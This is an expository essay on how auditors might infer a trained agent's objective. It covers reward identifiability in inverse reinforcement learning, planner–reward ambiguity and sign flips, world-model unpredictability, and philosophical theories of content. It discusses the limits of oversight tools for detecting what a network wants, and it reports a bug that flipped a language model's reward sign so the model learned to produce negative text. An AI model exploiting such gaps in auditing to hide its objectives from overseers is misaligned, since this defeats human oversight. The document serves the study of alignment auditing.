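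Skalse and colleagues proved that the same thing happens in general. For any reward function R₁, training dynamics τ₁, new dynamics τ₂, and table L(s, a) of target numbers, there is a reward function R₂ that differs from R₁ only by redistribution under τ₁ and whose average reward under τ₂ equals L(s, a) wherever the two dynamics differ. For each such state and action, R₂ has to satisfy one linear equation under the old probabilities and one under the new. Two different probability distributions are never multiples of each other, because each sums to 1, so the two equations always have a common solution.

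Wherever the dynamics change, a Q-function therefore puts essentially no constraint on the reward function that an auditor infers from it. Neither does a policy, or anything else that can be computed from a Q-function. Skalse and Abate showed that such a change in a single state is enough to remove any guarantee that the inferred reward function has the right optimal policies.

In one example, an agent moves on a slippery grid. When it tries to go right, it is equally likely to land directly to the right, up and to the right, or down and to the right. One reward function rewards landing directly to the right. Another penalizes it, but rewards landing on the two diagonal cells enough to make up the difference. Both give an average reward of 1 for trying to go right, −1 for trying to go left, and 0 for trying to go up or down. If the agent stops slipping, the first function rewards it for going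 right and the second rewards it for going left.

### Stored values and fresh plans

Whether this ambiguity affects behaviour depends on how the agent uses its values. An agent that has learned the values 1 for a and 0.5 for b, and keeps using them unchanged, will still choose a when s₂ becomes 90 per cent likely, whichever reward function it had in training. An auditor who has read the two values can predict this without knowing the reward function. If training used reward 2, the agent will now lose 0.6 on average each time it chooses a, until further training lowers the stored value of a.

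Another agent might have the same two values but recalculate them from a reward function and a model of its surroundings. Once its model includes the new odds, it will stay with a under reward 1 and switch to b under reward 2. The auditor can't tell which from the old Q-values. But this agent must contain something that scores s₁ and s₂ separately, or it couldn't calculate the new average. The auditor could look for those scores instead of trying to infer them from the Q-function.

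The theorem is therefore most troublesome for an auditor who can read only the values of an agent that replans. Real systems may both use stored values and replan, such as chess engines that combine a stored evaluation function with search. An auditor can test for replanning by telling the agent the new odds and checking whether its value for *a* changes before it experiences them. If the value stays at 1, the agent may be relying on stored values, or it may be replanning with reward 1. If it drops to −0.6, the agent is replanning, and the new value also gives a clue to its reward function.

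### How far the result reaches

The theorem applies only when rewards depend on the next state. If the reward depends only on the current state and action, it can't be redistributed across next states, and Skalse and colleagues note that the Q-function then determines the reward function uniquely. In the two-action example, the reward for a would be 1 whatever followed, so a would still be worth 1 after the odds changed. Such a reward could describe an agent that cares about pressing a button, but not one that cares about what the button does. Auditors will mostly be worried about the second kind of agent.

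The auditor could also avoid the problem if the agent collected 3 for *being* in s₁ and −1 for *being* in s₂, one step after taking action a. The agent's Q-values in those two states would then include the 3 and the −1, and the auditor could read them there. One can usually rewrite a task this way by adding states, but Skalse and colleagues warn that the data may not cover the added states. So the ambiguity depends partly on whether the agent has a separate value for each outcome.

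The theorem also allows any reward function, even a contrived one. If the probability of s₂ rose only from 50 to 51 per cent, a would be worth −0.6 only with rewards of 81 and −79. An auditor who knew that every reward was between −3 and 3 could be sure that a was still worth at least 0.96, well above b. A limit on the size of rewards gives some protection against small changes in the dynamics. It doesn't help if the probability of s₂ rises to 90 per cent, because reward 2 is within the limit.

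One could also favour simple reward functions. Skalse and Abate point out that if the true reward function is probably simple, a method that looks for a simple one will probably get close to it, provided that the simple candidates that fit the data are close to each other. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) makes assumptions of this sort about rewards that vary over time, such as that they change only rarely.

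But the candidates may not be close. Suppose the simplest reward function is the one that gives zero reward in as many states as possible. In the two-action example, the simplest functions that fit the original values then give 2 in one state and 0 in the other. When s₂ is 90 per cent likely, a is worth 0.2 if the reward of 2 is in s₁ and 1.8 if it is in s₂, so the best action differs between these two equally simple candidates. Someone who thought a constant reward was simplest would instead choose a reward of 1 in both states. Anyone who relies on simplicity needs separate evidence that training favours their kind of simplicity.

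The theorem limits only what an auditor can infer from a Q-function. An auditor could still learn more by reading the reward function itself, if the agent represents it, or by using other data. Skalse and colleagues prove that combining two data sources leaves less ambiguity than either alone, unless one already contains all the information in the other. For instance, if the auditor found that the agent preferred arriving in s₁ to arriving in s₂, that would rule out reward 1.

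An agent that sometimes gets such comparisons wrong can reveal more than one that never does. Perfect comparisons show only the order of the options. If the agent's mistakes follow the Boltzmann pattern, becoming more common as two options get closer in value, their frequency also shows how far apart the options are.

### Reading the same agent in several environments

A second environment with different odds can determine rewards that the first left ambiguous. Let r₁ and r₂ be the rewards for arriving in s₁ and s₂. With even odds, action a is worth 1, so r₁ + r₂ = 2. If the agent replans when s₂ becomes 90 per cent likely and now values action a at −0.6, then 0.1r₁ + 0.9r₂ = −0.6. Only r₁ = 3 and r₂ = −1 satisfy both equations. An action with ten possible next states would have ten unknown rewards, so the auditor would need ten linearly independent sets of odds.

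Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, showed how an experimenter could learn an agent's rewards by choosing its environments. They assumed an optimal agent whose reward depends only on its current state. The experimenter first pairs off the states and lets the agent stay where it is or move to the other state in the pair. The agent's choices show which state it prefers, and repeating this with new pairs identifies the best and worst states overall. For every other state, the experimenter then offers a choice between staying put and a gamble between the best and worst states. The odds at which the agent becomes indifferent give that state's reward on a scale from 0 (the worst state) to 1 (the best).

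Because the experimenter can test many states at once, the number of environments needed grows only with log(d/ε), where d is the number of states and ε is the permitted error. The experiments cannot determine the scale's units and zero point, which are arbitrary, and Amin and Singh reasonably regard this as a matter of notation. No experiment can rule out that the agent is indifferent to everything either, since any behaviour is optimal for such an agent.

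Few experimenters can rearrange the world so freely, so the paper also considers one who can only build walls in a maze. An agent that always takes the shortest path to square x might want only x, or it might also want square y a little. A different maze can show that y is rewarding, and another can show that the agent prefers y when y is at most 4 steps away and x is at least 11 steps away. In simulations on a 10 × 10 grid where the largest reward was 10, the largest error in any state's estimated reward still averaged more than 5 for the best method that used a single maze.

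Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, studied agents that get a bonus for randomness and whose rewards depend on the state and action. With n states and k actions there are nk unknown rewards, but the policy gives only n(k − 1) independent numbers, because the probabilities in each state add up to 1. The n missing numbers are the values of the states, and any choice of them fits the policy. The corridor has ten unknown rewards, and its policy gives five numbers, so five are missing. The paper also proves that the policies for two sufficiently different environments, or in some cases for two different discount factors, determine the reward function up to an added constant.

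A second environment can expose potential shaping, even though such shaping is harmless under any dynamics. A shaping term normally depends on the state the agent actually reaches, so it keeps cancelling when the dynamics change. But if the outcome is uncertain, a reward that depends only on state and action can include only the term's average under the old dynamics, which is wrong under the new ones.

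Recent work has extended these results without removing the need for varied environments. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that, with continuous states and actions, potential shaping still limits what one environment can reveal. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) gives an example of two grids that differ only in layout. A reward function learned in the first grid works in both, but learning in the second leaves an ambiguity that can cause failures in the first, even with unlimited feedback. According to *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a learned reward function works better in a new environment the more the dynamics of the two training environments differ, as measured by the angle between them.

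Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, let the learner choose the environments in which it sees demonstrations. Their method estimates which environment would reveal most about the still-uncertain parts of the reward function, and collects a demonstration there. On small simulated tasks with 20 states, they trained the learner on 100 demonstrations from ten environments, then tested it in 1,000 new ones. When the training environments were all about equally different, the worst loss in a new environment was about 0.03, against 0.18 for a learner that saw only one training environment. Taking the environments in turn did almost as well as choosing them. When some environments were much more alike than others, choosing had a clearer advantage, with a loss of 0.13 against 0.20 for taking turns and 0.24 for a single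 environment.

In a separate test, the method often chose mazes that nobody could solve. If walls block every goal but leave the rest of the maze open, the demonstrator wanders at random, which shows that no square it can reach is better than another.

Villin and colleagues also proved that the error in a new environment has two parts, only one of which shrinks as demonstrations accumulate. The other comes from aspects of the reward function that matter in the new environment but make no difference in any training environment, so more demonstrations can't reduce it. Their rewards depend only on state and action, so redistribution doesn't arise. An auditor who had to allow for redistribution would need an even greater variety of training environments.

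All of these methods assume that the reward function stays the same across environments and that the agent has adapted to each one. An agent that replans can adapt by updating its model. A network that relies on stored values would need more training in each new environment, and that training might change the objective the auditor is trying to identify.

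## Separating what a system wants from what it believes and how it decides

Nobody can infer a reward function from behaviour without assuming something about how the agent turns rewards into actions. Amin and Singh assumed an optimal agent, and Cao and colleagues assumed one that gets a bonus for randomness. Skalse and Abate call such an assumption a behavioural model, and they don't expect anyone to write an error-free one for humans.

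The assumption matters because an agent's actions depend on its objective, its beliefs and its way of deciding, and a change in one can cancel out a change in another. The corridor robot goes east if it wants to be near the charger and believes the charger is in cell 5, but also if it wants to avoid the charger and believes it is in cell 1. It also goes east if it knows the charger is in cell 5, wants to avoid it, and always picks the action that serves its objective worst.

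Someone who knows two of a system's goals, beliefs and decision rule can sometimes work out the third. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a review of methods from economics and machine learning, describes a study of where professional tennis players aim their serves. The researchers could safely assume that a server wants to win the game, so they set the reward at 1 for winning and 0 for losing. They then inferred what the players believed about their chances from their choices at each score, with some restrictions on the form those beliefs could take. An auditor of a neural network may have to work out its goals, beliefs and decision rule all at once.

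### Any reward function fits any behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, combine beliefs and decision-making in a single object, the planner. A planner p is a function that takes a reward function R and returns a policy, and contains all of the agent's rationality, biases and false beliefs. A pair (p, R) is compatible with a policy π if p(R) = π. The paper is about inferring human preferences, but the mathematics applies to any agent.

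They assume that the observer already knows the whole policy, including what the agent would do in situations that never arise, so moving the charger again would teach the observer nothing. Even so, for every policy π and every reward function R, some planner p satisfies p(R) = π. The proof takes one line, because p can be the planner that returns π whatever reward function it receives.

Here are five pairs that all send the corridor robot east:

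| Planner | Reward function |
|---|---|
| Choose the best action | Higher nearer the east wall |
| Choose the worst action | Lower nearer the east wall |
| Go east, whatever the reward function | Zero everywhere |
| Choose the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for going east, 0 for going west |
| Choose the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for going east, 0 for going west |

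Armstrong and Mindermann call the last three degenerate, because they put all the information about the policy into either the planner or the reward function and leave the other nearly empty.

This ignorance could be a problem for anyone who wants to act on the agent's behalf. Armstrong and Mindermann use a result about corrupted reward signals to show that a helper can't remove the risk by compromising between the possible reward functions. Whatever policy the helper follows, some reward function that fits the agent's behaviour makes the helper's loss at least half the worst possible loss.

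### Why simplicity does not settle it

Scientists usually avoid contrived explanations by preferring simple ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of something. Applying the planner p to the reward R in any compatible pair easily produces the policy, so no pair can be much simpler than the policy. The degenerate pairs are also easy to build from the policy, for instance by attaching a reward of zero to it or by giving a reward of 1 to whichever action it selects. They are therefore about as simple as a compatible pair can be.

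The argument assumes a reasonable programming language, since someone could design one that expresses the intended pair as a single character. Simplicity still fails to identify the intended pair if we count a program's running time as well as its length, or if we measure only the planner or only the reward function. Requiring the planner and reward function to be about equally complex would exclude the three degenerate pairs, but not other pairs that divide the policy between them arbitrarily.

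Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that the intended pair is probably more complex than the degenerate ones. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. A pair that treats this as a bias has to specify the size of the bias in every situation, whereas the policy only specifies what people pay. *Preferences and biases, the information argument* makes the simpler point that preferences and biases together contain more information than the full policy.

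This half of the argument is weaker, and Armstrong and Mindermann label it a conjecture. The shortest description that produces a policy can contain more information than the policy itself. If a chess engine chooses its moves with an evaluation function and a search, the shortest program for those moves may consist of that function and that search. Every degenerate pair would then have to include both, and would be slightly longer. Simplicity might therefore favour the right pair by a few symbols, at least in a system that has separate parts for valuing and choosing.

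But researchers still need some assumptions that they can't get from behaviour, about which reward functions are likely and what counts as roughly rational. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions. They think people share many of them, which would explain why we often agree about what others want. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) accepts their result and concludes that any method that relies on behaviour alone must make strong assumptions about how rewards lead to actions.

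### The sign flip

One rival is about as simple as the intended pair even if the intended pair is the simplest of all. For any planner p, define −p as the planner that treats each reward function as p would treat its negative, so that (−p)(R) = p(−R). Then

(−p)(−R) = p(−(−R)) = p(R).

An agent that maximises R therefore acts exactly like one that minimises −R. From cell 3, the corridor robot compares the values of cell 2 (0.4) and cell 4 (0.8) and moves to cell 4, which has the higher value. If its value unit gave −0.4 and −0.8 and the rest of the network chose the lower value, the robot would still move to cell 4.

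As long as the two parts stay together, the versions differ only in description. They give the same action in every situation, and therefore the same predictions. Physicists could likewise swap the words "positive" and "negative" for electric charge without changing any experiment. Engineers often write the same task either as a reward to maximise or as a cost to minimise, and training could produce a network that does either. An auditor who finds a unit whose output is lowest near the charger shouldn't conclude that the robot dislikes chargers, because the unit may represent a cost.

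The sign becomes dangerous when someone moves the reward function from one agent to another. *Preferences as an instinctive stance* distinguishes between attributing preferences to people to predict their behaviour and attributing them to satisfy those preferences. The sign flip doesn't change the predictions, but it reverses what counts as satisfying the preferences. If an engineer copies the values −0.2, −0.4, −0.6, −0.8 and −1.0 into a new robot that maximises them, the robot will head for the west wall.

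*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) describes how much harm a wrong sign can do, although the cause there was a bug. The researchers were training a language model to write text with positive sentiment, and the bug reversed the sign of the reward. That alone would normally have led to incoherent text, but the bug also reversed the sign of a penalty for straying from natural language. The model therefore learned to write fluent text with negative sentiment, which the researchers called "maximally bad output".

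Some recent methods extract a reward function from a language model for use in further training. Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Generalist Reward Models*, proved that any model trained to predict the next token already contains a reward function, equivalent to one that a form of inverse reinforcement learning would infer. According to the survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), the proof treats the model's logits, its scores for each possible next token, as a Q-function and assumes that the training text came from near-optimal experts. That assumption determines the sign of the reward function, because if the writers had been trying to choose the worst words, the same logits would give its negative. The reward function also reflects what the writers were trying to achieve, which may differ from what the model is trying to achieve.

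In *The Alignment Auditor*, Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025) trained language models to avoid toxic text, using a toxicity classifier as the reward. They then tried to infer that reward from pairs of outputs, one from the trained model and one from the original, and tested what happens when a second training run uses the inferred reward. To infer it, they assumed that the trained model prefers its own output, with a probability that rises with the difference in reward. Their method starts by treating each possible reward function and its negative as equally likely, so if they had assumed the opposite preference, they would have inferred the exact negative, which would have fitted the data just as well.

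Bou and colleagues processed the data in five rounds, and the range of plausible reward functions shrank each time. When they trained the original model on the first round's estimate, it learned to avoid toxic words by repeating itself, drifting off topic and breaking off abruptly. Estimates from later rounds reduced toxicity about as much as the true classifier did. This is better evidence that the inferred reward function is useful for training than that it is the model's true objective, though Bou and colleagues take it as strong evidence that they had recovered that objective. They got the sign of the reward right because they had trained the expert model themselves and knew which outputs it was supposed to favour.

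An engineer could catch a complete sign reversal by first testing an extracted reward function in the training corridor. If the new robot heads west there, the sign is wrong. But this test would miss a reward function that goes wrong only after somebody moves the charger.

### Whether the internals supply labels

Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem concerns what an observer can infer from the policy, but an auditor with white-box access can also examine the model's internals. In an appendix, they describe Alice playing poker against Bob. She has a full house, which loses only if Bob holds the two remaining tens, and he has been betting confidently. She calls. She may want the money and believe, based on the odds, that Bob's hand is probably weaker. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and take his confidence as a sign that he has the tens. The two reward functions are exact negatives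 of each other in this situation, but her beliefs also differ, so she calls in both cases.

Suppose Alice is a computer program. One version estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if the chance is above 0.5. The other estimates her chance from Bob's behaviour and calls if the chance is *below* 0.5. Anyone who reads the code can tell which version wants money, provided the variable names mean what they seem to mean.

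A neural network has no such names. White-box access to one is like having a program whose names are all random strings. An auditor can trace each calculation but still has to work out which parts are beliefs, which are preferences and which select actions. Access that comes with those parts labelled is sometimes called structured white-box access. Without names, the second program computes a number x from Bob's behaviour and calls if x is below 0.5. Alice is calling in order to win if x is the chance that Bob wins, but in order to lose if x is the chance that she wins.

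A natural reply is that we can label a part by its role in the system. For example, if x is usually low in hands that Bob goes on to win, then x tracks Alice's chance of winning. We could also expect beliefs to change quickly with new evidence and preferences to change slowly or not at all. These tests would rule out most possible labellings, and they aren't arbitrary, because they express much of what people mean by "belief" and "preference".

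They still rely on assumptions about the agent. Alice might wrongly think that Bob bets confidently only when he is bluffing. In that case, x could be her estimate of *Bob's* chance of winning, even though x is low when he wins. To reject this reading, an auditor has to assume that her beliefs are roughly accurate. That assumption is often reasonable within the training distribution, because training tends to correct beliefs that repeatedly reduce an agent's reward, but it is less safe elsewhere.

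Access to internals also allows a test that observation alone can't provide. A planner maps every possible reward function to behaviour, but watching the agent shows what its planner does with only one, the agent's own. An auditor who can change the values inside the network can see what the planner does with others. With the corridor robot in cell 3, the auditor could raise the value for cell 2 to 2.0. If the robot turns west, that rules out a planner that goes east whatever the reward function. Functional roles are therefore more informative than the purely behavioural argument suggests.

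This test can't rule out the sign flip, because (−p)(−R) equals p(R) for every R, including any that the auditor inserts. The simplest remedy is to adopt the convention that an outcome is rewarding if the rest of the network acts to bring it about. This is enough to predict behaviour, and to give the reward function to another optimiser that uses the same sign. It doesn't settle whether a person who keeps acting against their own interests really wants to, which depends partly on whether the right interpretation is the one that makes an agent look most rational.

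Functional roles are also less helpful if no single part of the system fills them. The chess program in Dennett's example tended to bring its queen out early, although nothing in it represented that aim. An observer could credit the program with a "preference" for early queen moves, but could not identify any part of it as that preference.

Researchers can avoid the labelling problem when they already know the correct labels. *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories* (2026) trained a system to infer simulated agents' desires, beliefs and goals from their paths, using correct labels from the simulator during training. The paper acknowledges that its results can be checked because those labels exist, and doesn't claim that behaviour alone would identify them. The agents were also approximately rational, taking nearly the shortest path to their goals.

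### When only the beliefs are unknown

An agent can be unpredictable even when its objective is known, because observers may not know its beliefs. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) assume that an AI maximises a utility variable that observers can see in the data, and that it is grounded, meaning that its beliefs about the effects of each decision in the training environment are correct. Observers don't know the AI's world model, the account of how things cause one another that it uses to predict what would happen in a new environment.

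In their example, a medical AI chooses between two treatments, here called A and B, and tries to make as many patients healthy as possible. In training, A works for 40 per cent of patients and B for 60 per cent. Doctors then want to use the AI for patients who also take a second drug, which gives everyone a blood pressure that only 40 per cent of the training patients had. Two world models that fit the training data perfectly disagree about what happens next:

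| Situation | A works for | B works for |
|---|---|---|
| Training, under either model | 40% | 60% |
| With the second drug, under the first model | 20% | 80% |
| With the second drug, under the second model | 80% | 40% |
| With the second drug, under any model that fits | 20–80% | 40–100% |

The AI will choose B if it has learned the first model and A if it has learned the second. Its training behaviour does not show which it has learned.

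The last row follows from what training reveals. Among the 40 per cent of patients who already had the new blood pressure, A worked for half and B for all, so A is sure to work for 20 per cent of all patients and B for 40 per cent. Training never showed how either treatment would work in the other 60 per cent once their blood pressure was changed, so each treatment might help all of them or none.

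Bellot and colleagues define the preference gap as how much more utility the AI expects from one decision than from another. In the worst case for treatment B, B works for 40 per cent and treatment A for 80 per cent, a gap of −0.4. In the worst case for A, A works for 20 per cent and B for 100 per cent, a gap of −0.8. Both gaps are negative, so an observer can't rule out either treatment.

An AI is *weakly predictable* in a new situation if observers can rule out at least one decision under every world model that fits the data. It is *strongly predictable* if they can rule out all but one. Theorem 1 gives the exact condition for weak predictability after an intervention that fixes some variables, as the second drug does. One decision must be better than another even if the first goes as badly as possible, and the second as well as possible, wherever the training data give no information.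 The AI then won't choose the second decision. If no pair of decisions meets this condition, then for any decision, some world model fits the data and makes that decision at least as good as the others.

The AI's choice is therefore easier to predict if the new situation was common in training. Suppose 90 per cent of the training patients had the new blood pressure, and A worked for half of them and B for all. B would then work for at least 90 per cent of all training patients and A for at most 55 per cent, so the AI would have to choose B. With these success rates, the choice becomes predictable once more than two-thirds of the training patients have the new blood pressure.

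Watching the AI in several training environments can also narrow the bounds. But if the AI learns only that something about blood pressure has changed, and not how, its earlier behaviour doesn't rule out any decision. Small errors in its beliefs widen the bounds. When Bellot and colleagues allowed its probabilities to differ slightly from the true ones, the worst-case gaps grew to −0.55 and −0.88.

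All of these figures depend on knowing the utility variable. The AI might be maximising its own measure of health, which usually agrees with the doctors' measure. If its measure indicates health in at least 90 per cent of the cases where the doctors' measure does, the worst-case gaps are no lower than −0.64 and −0.82. If nobody knows how the two measures are related, the bound falls to −1, the lowest value possible, and nothing about the AI's choice can be inferred from past behaviour.

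An auditor with access to the AI's internals could look for its prediction of how treatment A would work at the new blood pressure and judge its actions against that belief. Such a prediction might not exist, because Bellot and colleagues use a world model as a mathematical description of behaviour and make no claim about the network's internals. If it does exist, reading it before any patient takes the second drug could show which treatment the AI will choose.

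## What could make one objective the right reading

The three versions of the corridor robot are named for how they compute their values: the cell-number robot, the distance robot and the averaging robot. They behave identically in training but differently once somebody moves the charger to cell 2. An auditor could know all this, every weight and the full training record, and still be unsure whether a robot's goal was the charger or the wall. The answer depends on what gives an internal state its content.

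Philosophers have mostly discussed this question for beliefs and perceptions. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (Landau and Keren, 2026) explains the difficulty with a problem raised by the philosopher Jerry Fodor. A brain state that usually occurs when someone sees a dog may also occur when they see a horse in poor light. If the state means whatever causes it, it means "dog or horse in poor light", and the person isn't mistaken about the horse. The causes also form a chain, from the dog to the light it reflects to the image on the retina, and correlation alone doesn't show which link the state is about. The robot's value unit has the same problem, since its output is highest at the charger, at the wall, and at anything else that was always in cell 5.

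### What training selected

Teleosemantic theories, which the philosopher Ruth Millikan developed in the 1980s, hold that what a state represents depends on its function. A heart both pumps blood and makes noise, but only the pumping explains why animals with hearts survived, so pumping is its function. On these theories, a state represents whatever it helped the system's ancestors deal with. Landau and Keren note that the philosopher Nicholas Shea extends this account to functions that come from learning or design, so a network's training can take the place of evolution.

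The standard test case is the frog. Frogs snap at small, dark, moving things, which in a pond are mostly flies, but they also snap at lead pellets. Some cells in the frog's visual system fire before it snaps. On Millikan's view, these cells represent food, because catching food kept frogs alive. Karen Neander, another defender of teleosemantics, held that they represent something small, dark and moving, because those are the features the cells respond to. Fodor thought natural selection couldn't settle the matter, since any frog that caught the flies also caught the small dark things.

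Training rewarded reaching the charger and the wall together, but the reward was for the charger. If the engineers had moved the charger, the reward would have moved with it. Millikan's approach therefore implies that the goal is the charger, even for the cell-number robot. On Neander's approach, that robot's goal is the wall, or just cell 5, because its value unit responds only to the cell number.

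Training history rules out some rival objectives. For example, "Be near the charger if it is in cell 5, and otherwise be near the west wall" fits everything the robot did, but the part about the west wall never earned a reward. History can't so easily rule out objectives aimed at other links in the causal chain, such as the green light on the charger or the number 1 that the training program recorded after each success.

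In *Making AI Intelligible*, Cappelen and Dever (2021) describe an imaginary credit-scoring network that learned to match the scores human assessors had given in millions of old cases. They start from the idea that its outputs are about credit risk because of this training. With other data, the same program might have learned to judge people's political affiliation. But the training fits "what an assessor would have said" at least as well as "how risky this borrower is", and the two differ wherever the assessors were prejudiced.

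Auditors face a more serious problem if a robot's goal is whatever its reward was for. Two training runs could start with the same weights and make the same random choices, but one could reward touching the charger and the other touching the east wall. Since the charger never leaves cell 5, the rewards come at the same steps and the finished networks are identical. The two robots would then have different goals even though they would behave the same way in every corridor, and no examination of their internals could reveal the difference.

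Donald Davidson's "Swampman" raises a similar difficulty. Lightning strikes a swamp and by chance produces an exact copy of a human being. The copy has no evolutionary history or past learning, so classical teleosemantics implies that its states have no content. Landau and Keren report that Shea accepts this for the moment of creation but holds that the states acquire content as the copy learns from success and failure. A network whose weights came about by chance would likewise have no goal at first, even if it acted exactly like a trained one.

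An auditor should still read the training record. It shows what triggered the reward and which features always occurred with that trigger, and so which rival objectives need testing, but it can't show which objective the network learned. *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (2026) points out a further limit of teleosemantics, which explains what determines the content of existing representations but not how a system comes to have them. If a robot's weights make it output "east" for every input, its training history doesn't show that it represents a goal.

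### What the rest of the network does with it

Another approach is to look at what a state causes. Chalmers gives a classic version, in which a system desires something, roughly, when it acts in ways that would bring that thing about if its beliefs were true.

In all three robots, the circuit that reads the value unit compares two numbers and moves the robot towards the higher one. This shows that the robot approaches high values, but not what the values track. To find that out, an auditor has to follow the whole loop from the sensors to the wheels. The cell-number robot goes to the wall wherever the charger is, and the distance robot goes to the charger. With the charger in cell 2, the averaging robot can end up anywhere from cell 2 to cell 5, which fits a goal of being near both the charger and the wall. Judging goals by how the values are used therefore gives different goals to robots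 that behave differently, which judging by the reward's purpose does not.

However, the condition "if its beliefs were true" still allows someone to say that the cell-number robot wants the charger and wrongly believes the charger is in cell 5. An auditor can object that some part of the network should then encode this belief, and that changing that part should send the robot elsewhere. The only candidate is the weight of 0.2 by which the unit multiplies the cell number. Changing it to −0.2 would send the robot to cell 1, but the same weight would also have to encode the desire. If nobody can change what the robot believes without changing what it wants, there is little reason to say it has both a belief and a desire.

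Looking at how a model uses a representation also leaves too many outcomes that could be its objective. A robot that reaches the charger also warms its battery and leaves tyre marks on the floor of cell 5. Auditors can separate some of these outcomes by arranging for one to happen without the others. For example, they could unplug the charger, or put its green light on a different box, and see where the robot goes.

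Chalmers reports that it is increasingly common to combine use with information, meaning what a state correlates with. Information works well for perception but less well for abstract concepts such as democracy. Use works better for those, but often leaves several contents possible. Use and information can also point to different contents. In 2024, researchers found a feature in Anthropic's language model Claude 3 Sonnet that responded to mentions and pictures of the Golden Gate Bridge. When they amplified it, the model kept returning to that bridge in its answers. But other bridges can activate the feature too, so its causes suggest a broader content than its effects do.

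The answer based on use gives an auditor the most to test, because anyone with access to the network can change one of its internal states and observe the effect. But a test covers only the conditions in which it was run. If the charger has always been in cell 5, raising the value for cell 2 will make the robot go there, but it won't show which cell would get the highest value if the charger moved.

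### The less contrived goal

David Lewis held that some properties are more natural than others, because things that share them really are alike. He thought that when two interpretations of someone fit equally well, the one with the more natural contents is correct. He used this idea against Putnam's argument about reference, which resembles Newman's objection.

Naturalness rules out goals that switch from the charger to the west wall for no reason, and goals such as "be near the charger until 2040". It doesn't help much in choosing between the charger and the east wall, because both are ordinary objects with short names. People might call "charger" the more natural goal because a robot needs power, but that is a judgement about what would be sensible for the robot, not about which property is more natural.

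How simple an objective is may also depend on the network. The cell-number robot can represent "further east" with a single weight, but it cannot represent "nearer the charger" because it has no information about the charger. For a robot with a colour camera, "nearer the green light" may be simpler than either.

Research on the board game Othello suggests that a network's categories can differ from the obvious human ones. Friedman and Duede (2026) point out in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* that probes give very different results depending on whether researchers label the squares by colour or relative to the player whose turn it is. Kenneth Li and colleagues needed non-linear probes to find black and white tiles, but later researchers found that linear probes were enough to find which tiles belonged to the player about to move. Most spectators would describe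 the board by colour, but "mine" and "yours" are more useful to a network that has to predict both players' moves.

Some of a network's categories might have no name. Cappelen and Dever (2024), in *AI with Alien Content and Alien Metasemantics*, imagine a system that searches medical, weather and traffic data to find out why people in a community are dying younger. It identifies a crucial factor whose instances include certain hospital patients, a flock of migratory birds and a recent high-pressure system, but nobody can say what these have in common. Cappelen and Dever suggest that people might still understand such a system by finding a similar enough human concept. This could be risky for a goal. "Be near the charger" is similar enough to "be near the wall" for any purpose in training, but someone who settled for it would be wrong in the new corridor.

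If all networks ended up with the same categories, auditors could at least learn one measure of naturalness and use it everywhere. Landau and Keren discuss a hypothesis of this kind, that larger models increasingly represent the world in the same way. The main evidence comes from comparing which inputs two models represent as similar to each other. These patterns match more closely as the models get larger and better. But a follow-up study found that larger models also have more chances to match by accident. Correcting for this removed many of the effects, though some similarities at a more local level remained. Landau and Keren add that even a real match wouldn't show what the models' states represent.

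An auditor can test naturalness if it is treated as a prediction about training. The auditor could train many robots with the charger beside the wall, move the charger, and count how many go to its new location. That count would estimate the odds that the next robot trained the same way will follow the charger. But no such experiment can test Lewis's claim that the more natural reading is the true one.

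### What makes the best sense of the behaviour

Interpretationists start from the whole pattern of behaviour instead of individual states. Lederman and Mahowald, in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, define the view as the claim that a system has beliefs, desires and intentions if and only if the hypothesis that it has them explains its behaviour well. They argue that this view offers a simple account of how language models can invent names for new things, which is hard to explain if a model only passes on meanings from its training text. On this view, a model could have a desire that doesn't correspond to any particular internal part, so an auditor could search the network thoroughly without finding it.

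Lewis's "Radical Interpretation" (1974) asks how an interpreter who knows every physical fact about an ordinary man, Karl, could work out what he believes and wants. Elliott's *Radical Misinterpretation* (2023) defends the theory and argues that Lewis required Karl to be only near enough rational, although many readers think Lewis assumed perfect rationality. On Elliott's reading, the right interpretation makes Karl's actions broadly sensible given his beliefs and desires, and his beliefs broadly sensible given what he has seen.

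Elliott also explains that for Lewis, contents are labels that people assign to whole systems of belief and desire. We use numbers for temperatures because the relations among the numbers match the relations among the temperatures, but a hot object doesn't represent a number. In the same way, we might say that someone's mental state gives high utility to having coffee because that state normally causes more coffee-seeking than other states do. What the parts of the brain represent is a separate question.

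Suppose the cell-number robot has a camera that shows the charger in cell 2, and it still drives to the wall. The wall is the better interpretation of its goal, because a robot seeking the charger would be ignoring clear evidence. But if the robot can't detect the charger, its behavior is reasonable under either goal, because a belief that the charger is in cell 5 would have been true every time so far.

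Lewis would probably have accepted that the second case has no definite answer. According to Elliott, he thought everyday psychology settles little about rare or unusual cases, since "the advantage of being prepared is not worth the bother". This is reasonable for a theory of what ordinary people want, but it is less help to an auditor, who is worried about those cases in particular.

Some interpretationists claim more. Byrne's *Interpretivism* finds in Davidson and Dennett the bold idea that our best judgements of someone's beliefs and desires cannot differ from the truth about them. Lederman and Simon Goldstein call their own version "objective interpretationism", and one of them, in a comment on the Substack newsletter pauldfr, rejected the suggestion that the states it attributes are not really mental states. Even if they are right, an auditor knows less than an ideal interpreter. Lewis's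 interpreter may use facts about what Karl would have done in other circumstances. For the robot, these include where it would go if the charger moved, which is what the auditor hoped to learn from its goal.

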